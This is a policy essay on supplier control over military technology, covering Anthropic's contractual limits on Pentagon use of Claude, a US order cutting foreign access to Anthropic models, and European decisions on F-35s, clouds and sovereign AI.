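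These precedents help Anthropic less than they seem to. A ban on copying software protects the seller's property, whereas a ban on autonomous attacks restricts how the military fights. A closer precedent is Anthropic's own contract, which the Pentagon renewed in the summer of 2025 with both restrictions intact, according to a discussion published by the Hoover Institution. The government therefore agreed to the restrictions, and it was entitled to refuse them when negotiating the next contract.

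Wiblin's main reply is that refusing to do something is different from commanding others. He thinks democracy requires people to be free to refuse work they object to, and that state offers nobody can refuse are a mark of undemocratic countries. A carpenter who won't build a gallows does not decide whether the state executes people, as long as there are other carpenters.

### When no other supplier is ready

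In February 2026 the Pentagon had no other vendor for some of its work, because Claude was the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). A defence official told Axios, "The problem for these guys is they are that good."

By September, after about seven months, the Pentagon had switched about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to others, and its chief technology officer expected to finish within weeks, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). PBS reported that, before the break, a Georgetown University analyst had predicted that Anthropic would have limited bargaining power because Meta, Google and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

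The military could therefore buy elsewhere, but switching took months, and the United States was at war with Iran for part of that time. During such a transition, a vendor that could switch off its model would have real power over operations. Anthropic could not do that, and it offered to help with the move. A contractual limit would still have restricted any commander who meant to honour it.

An earlier refusal had a similar effect. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Wildeford says analysts were left without the tools they had been promised and that some programmes had to start again. Thayer emphasises that Palantir was ready to take Google's place. Both are probably right, since a military can lose time even when another supplier is available.

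A vendor with a large and lasting lead would be a harder case. Suppose one company's model could plan an air campaign in an hour, while every rival's model needed a week. If the company refused to let the military use its model for this, it would in effect decide how fast the country could fight. The company still would not be giving orders, but the government would have no comparable alternative.

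Thompson takes this possibility furthest. Amodei has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if AI is that powerful, its makers are building a power base that could rival the military, which no government will tolerate. He thinks Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei. *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, from the economics blog Noahpinion, reaches a related conclusion, that a nation-state must keep a monopoly on the use of force.

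Wiblin replies that Thompson moves from predicting what a powerful government will do to treating it as acceptable. He adds that a government afraid of private superweapons would regulate the whole industry, but this one punished a single company over contract terms and signed up its competitors. That contrast is good evidence about the administration's motives, but it doesn't answer Thompson's structural point, which would stand even if a more careful government made it.

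But the structural point is a better argument for legislation than for demanding that vendors give way voluntarily. If one company's model became indispensable, Congress could require the company to supply it, set the price and specify which uses the requirement covers. Courts could review the result. The public would then have decided through its representatives, which is what people who raise the objection want. Without such a law, a vendor's refusal leaves the government with a worse product, which governments routinely accept from suppliers.

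### Dependence on someone else's government

A foreign buyer, unlike a domestic one, cannot legislate to compel its supplier. If an American company or the American government withholds something that Denmark's air force needs, the Danish parliament cannot force either of them to provide it. The sovereignty objection abroad is therefore that a state should be able to decide for itself when to defend itself, but a supplier that can stop the state's weapons shares in that decision and answers to another country's voters.

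In June 2026, buyers of AI saw how quickly a supplier's government could intervene. On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to it-daily's *After Claude Fable 5 Ban*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company shut off both models for all customers within hours to be sure of complying.

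The Wire reported that India lost access to these models days after reports that it had joined a select group of countries with access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview. A European Commission spokesperson said the Commission was assessing the implications for European users, according to *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*. *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) called the cutoff a stark warning about relying on foreign technology.

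The practical harm was probably small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* predicted that the two sides would soon agree, partly because the order also locked out foreign staff whom American laboratories need. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 about two weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent that time ensuring the model had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

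No foreign army is publicly known to have lost a military system in those two weeks. But the order showed foreign customers that a government can force a vendor to break its promise of continuous service, even if the vendor wants to keep it.

### Four countries and the F-35

European governments had been arguing about American control of their weapons for more than a year by then. The F-35 depends on American parts, software and threat data, and the pause in aid to Ukraine in March 2025 made that dependence look more dangerous. Denmark, Portugal, Spain and Switzerland made different decisions about the aircraft.

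| Country | Position at the start of 2025 | Decision | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 27 ordered | Bought 16 more in October 2025 | Combat power, defence of its territory, contribution to NATO |
| Portugal | None ordered, although its air force favoured the F-35 | Had not chosen a new fighter by the end of 2025 | Predictability of allies, return for Portuguese industry |
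| Spain | None ordered, but under consideration | Ruled it out in August 2025 | Preference for European aircraft |
| Switzerland | 36 ordered | Kept the order but reduced it in December 2025 | Price |

Denmark had the strongest reason to worry, because Trump wanted to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory, and had refused to rule out force. In March 2025 Rasmus Jarlov, chair of the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. He said he could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Denmark's weapons if it refused.

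The Danish government nonetheless bought more F-35s. Defence Minister Troels Lund Poulsen said in July that additional F-35s "will be the way forward", Breaking Defense reported. In October Denmark budgeted 29 billion kroner for 16 more, which will bring the fleet to 43, according to Defense News (2025). AFP's *Denmark to buy 16 more US-made F-35 fighters after drone flights* (2025) noted that the announcement came two weeks after unidentified drones entered Danish airspace, and while other EU countries were considering European alternatives. MiGFlug's *Denmark Quietly Finalises Its Jump to 43 F-35s* later reported that the purchase had gone through.

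Danish officials also appealed to sovereignty, but in favour of the aircraft. General Michael Hyldgaard, the chief of defence, said the F-35 was already crucial to the "assertion of sovereignty", UK Defence Journal reported. The Danish Ministry of Defence says Denmark needs forces that include fighter aircraft to guarantee its own security as a sovereign state. A country that cannot intercept intruders also loses some independence, so it may be freer with jets that partly depend on Washington than with too few jets. Denmark already had the bases, pilots and spare parts for the F-35, and a second type of fighter would have cost more and taken years to introduce.

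A month earlier Denmark had chosen a Franco-Italian air defence system, SAMP/T, over the American Patriot. Officials cited price and delivery times, though many commentators saw the choice as a rebuke to Trump. The officials' explanation is plausible, since Denmark then bought more F-35s.

Portugal came closest to naming seller control as a reason to consider other suppliers. Nuno Melo, its defence minister, said in March 2025 that recent American behaviour had made allies' predictability an important consideration. He worried about limits on use, maintenance and components. In the same interview he said a European aircraft might benefit Portugal's economy, so it is hard to know how much the fear of American control would have mattered by itself.

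Spain's decision against the F-35 looks mostly like industrial policy. The government had promised to spend most of a €10.5 billion increase in its defence budget in Europe, and Airbus assembles the Eurofighter, a European alternative, near Madrid. Spain was also quarrelling with Trump over how much NATO members should spend. The decision will probably leave the Spanish navy without carrier jets once its ageing Harriers retire, because only the F-35B can replace them on its one aircraft carrier.

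Swiss critics had warned about dependence on the United States since before their government signed the contract in 2022, and the warnings grew louder when Trump imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods in August 2025. The government confirmed the purchase that month. It cut the order in December, after a dispute over money. Switzerland believed it had a fixed price, but the United States asked for 650 million to 1.3 billion francs more, so the government decided to buy only as many aircraft as the original budget of about 6 billion francs allowed.

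### The prosecutor's email

American sanctions on a prosecutor in The Hague did more than the F-35 to change European thinking about software. Trump imposed them in February 2025 on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. They forbid American companies to provide Khan with services. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

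Many European politicians concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court on Trump's orders. Microsoft denied this, saying it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. It did not explain publicly who had disconnected the account or whether the court had any real choice.

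Microsoft's account therefore corrects the popular story but doesn't refute its main point. The court kept its email, but one official lost his because a foreign government had put him on a list. A court that investigates powerful governments has good reason to be alarmed by that. In October it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government.

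In April 2025, before the story broke, Microsoft tried to reassure European customers by promising to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. But a vendor can lose in court, and it may have to obey the order while the case continues. In June a senior lawyer for Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement.

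### European clouds and European models

European institutions have started to pay for alternatives, though the sums are modest. In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids for cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years, or about €30 million a year for all the EU institutions that use the contract. It scored bidders on eight aspects of sovereignty, including their exposure to foreign law. Amazon alone plans to invest €7.8 billion by 2040 in a separate European cloud in Germany, which it says EU residents will operate. Some of the demand for sovereignty is therefore going to American companies that offer to reduce their own control.

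Germany's armed forces made the same compromise. In May 2025 their IT company, BWI, ordered a Google cloud system that runs in German data centres without a connection to Google or the internet. Neither Google nor the US government could switch it off remotely, but either could stop the supply of new versions. The German military therefore exchanged the risk of a sudden cut-off for the slower kind of dependence that F-35 operators accept.

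France has gone further with AI models. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the French language-model company. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, which are to run on French-controlled infrastructure. Mistral has also been building models for defence, as Constantin mentions. In February 2025 it partnered with Helsing, a German company that makes military AI and strike drones, to develop models that help crews understand a battlefield and communicate with their equipment.

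Germany has become an important customer for Helsing. The company is supplying AI for the electronic warfare version of Germany's Eurofighters, and it has delivered strike drones to Ukraine. In early 2026 German members of parliament approved the German army's first orders of strike drones from Helsing and a rival, Stark. Some members objected to Stark, even though its drones are made in Germany, because the American investor Peter Thiel owned a small share in the company.

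That standard is hard to meet. Mistral trains its models on American chips and has American investors, although its largest outside shareholder is ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines. If the United States banned the export of new chips, a European model would keep running, but its successor might be delayed.

Buying from a domestic vendor also brings back the first sovereignty objection. Helsing says it sells only to democracies, and a future French or German vendor could refuse a particular military use, as Anthropic did. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so such a vendor would have to rely on its contract, as Constantin explains. But the government would be in a stronger position than a foreign buyer. France can regulate Mistral, buy it or compel it to deliver, which it can't do to an American company. A 2023 French law widened the state's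 power to requisition goods and to put its own orders first.

### Does control drive buyers away?

The four F-35 decisions are weak evidence on whether fear of American control drives buyers away. If that fear were decisive, Denmark should have been the first to leave. Spain and Portugal had no contracts to break, so looking elsewhere cost them little, and both had industrial reasons to do so. Before 2025, decades of inspections, transfer restrictions and dependence on American support had not deterred Europeans from buying American arms. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the United States supplied 64% of the arms that European NATO members imported between 2020 and 2024, up from 52% in the previous five years.

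In Trump's second term, European governments faced tariffs, threats over Greenland, doubts about NATO and an abrupt halt to US intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and at the same time were under pressure to spend their growing defence budgets at home. A government that dislikes relying on Washington for all these reasons may cite a kill switch because voters easily understand it.

Switzerland is a cleaner test, this time as a seller. Swiss law requires buyers of Swiss ammunition to ask permission before passing it on. In 2022 Germany asked to send Ukraine about 12,000 Swiss-made rounds for the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank. Switzerland refused because of its neutrality. Germany had no broader dispute with Switzerland and no reason to fear it, but it ordered 300,000 rounds from the German company Rheinmetall, which set up a new production line in Germany.

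Swiss arms exports fell by 27% in 2023. The refusal doesn't explain the whole fall, because large deliveries to Qatar before the football World Cup had inflated the previous year's figure. But Swiss arms makers complained that European customers had begun to avoid them, and in December 2025 the Swiss parliament voted to relax the rules. These buyers had signed contracts that contained the restriction, and left only after the seller used its control during a war. They could also replace ammunition far more easily than a stealth fighter.

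European rules now directly penalise foreign control over weapons. The EU's SAFE programme, which lends member states up to €150 billion for weapons, generally limits components from outside the EU and a few partner countries to 35% of a product's cost. For complex systems such as air defences, the manufacturer must also be able to change the design without restrictions from other countries. The cost limit mainly protects European factories, but the design rule would make little sense except as a response to foreign control. It is therefore better evidence than any minister's speech that sellers lose business by keeping control.

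An AI vendor would probably lose customers faster than an aircraft maker would, unless its model were clearly better than the alternatives. European governments kept seeking access to Mythos after other countries had obtained it, because they thought they needed it for cybersecurity.

### Limiting allies while refusing limits

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises the June memorandum as barring any entity, "commercial or otherwise", from disabling without approval the AI that American forces depend on. A Danish or Ukrainian officer would want the same guarantee about American weapons. A week later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its best models.

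Whether this is inconsistent depends on the principle behind the memorandum. If the principle is that every people should control its own armed forces through elected leaders, it applies to Danes as much as to Americans. Danish voters did not choose the American president, just as American voters did not choose Amodei. If the principle is that an owner may set conditions on what it sells, Anthropic may limit Claude just as the United States may limit its exports. Thompson's argument from power avoids the contradiction because it concerns only what a strong state will tolerate, but it gives weaker states no reason to accept the result except their weakness.

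The best defence of the American position is that a government has a kind of authority a company lacks. A state that sends missiles to a country at war may be drawn into that war, and its citizens would suffer the consequences. International law also forbids it to help others commit serious violations. Its voters can remove the leaders who set the conditions, and Congress can change the export laws. When the United States restricted Ukraine's strikes on Russian territory, it was managing a danger to Americans. A company that restricts its own government has no population to protect, and voters cannot remove its leaders.

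This explains why a state may attach conditions to its exports. Buyers may still have good reason to object, because a Ukrainian government also has citizens to protect and answers to them. Companies may also be entitled to attach some conditions, since they have some responsibility for what their products do, and their limits are less dangerous because they cannot command anyone. A vendor's limits on its own government are easier to escape than that government's limits on its allies, because Washington can overrule a domestic vendor through legislation, while an ally has no such power over Washington.

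Anthropic's support for strict American export controls on chips also weakens its case, because the company accepts that governments may deny foreign countries powerful technology for security reasons. It can defend both positions by distinguishing between adversaries and allies, and between withholding technology and seizing control, but it cannot argue that buyers in general have a right to unrestricted use.

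How a restriction is imposed matters too. Anthropic wrote its two prohibitions into the contract before the Pentagon deployed Claude, and the Pentagon had months to negotiate over them. By contrast, the United States altered Ukraine's HIMARS launchers in secret, and foreign users of Fable 5 lost access within hours of an unexpected order.
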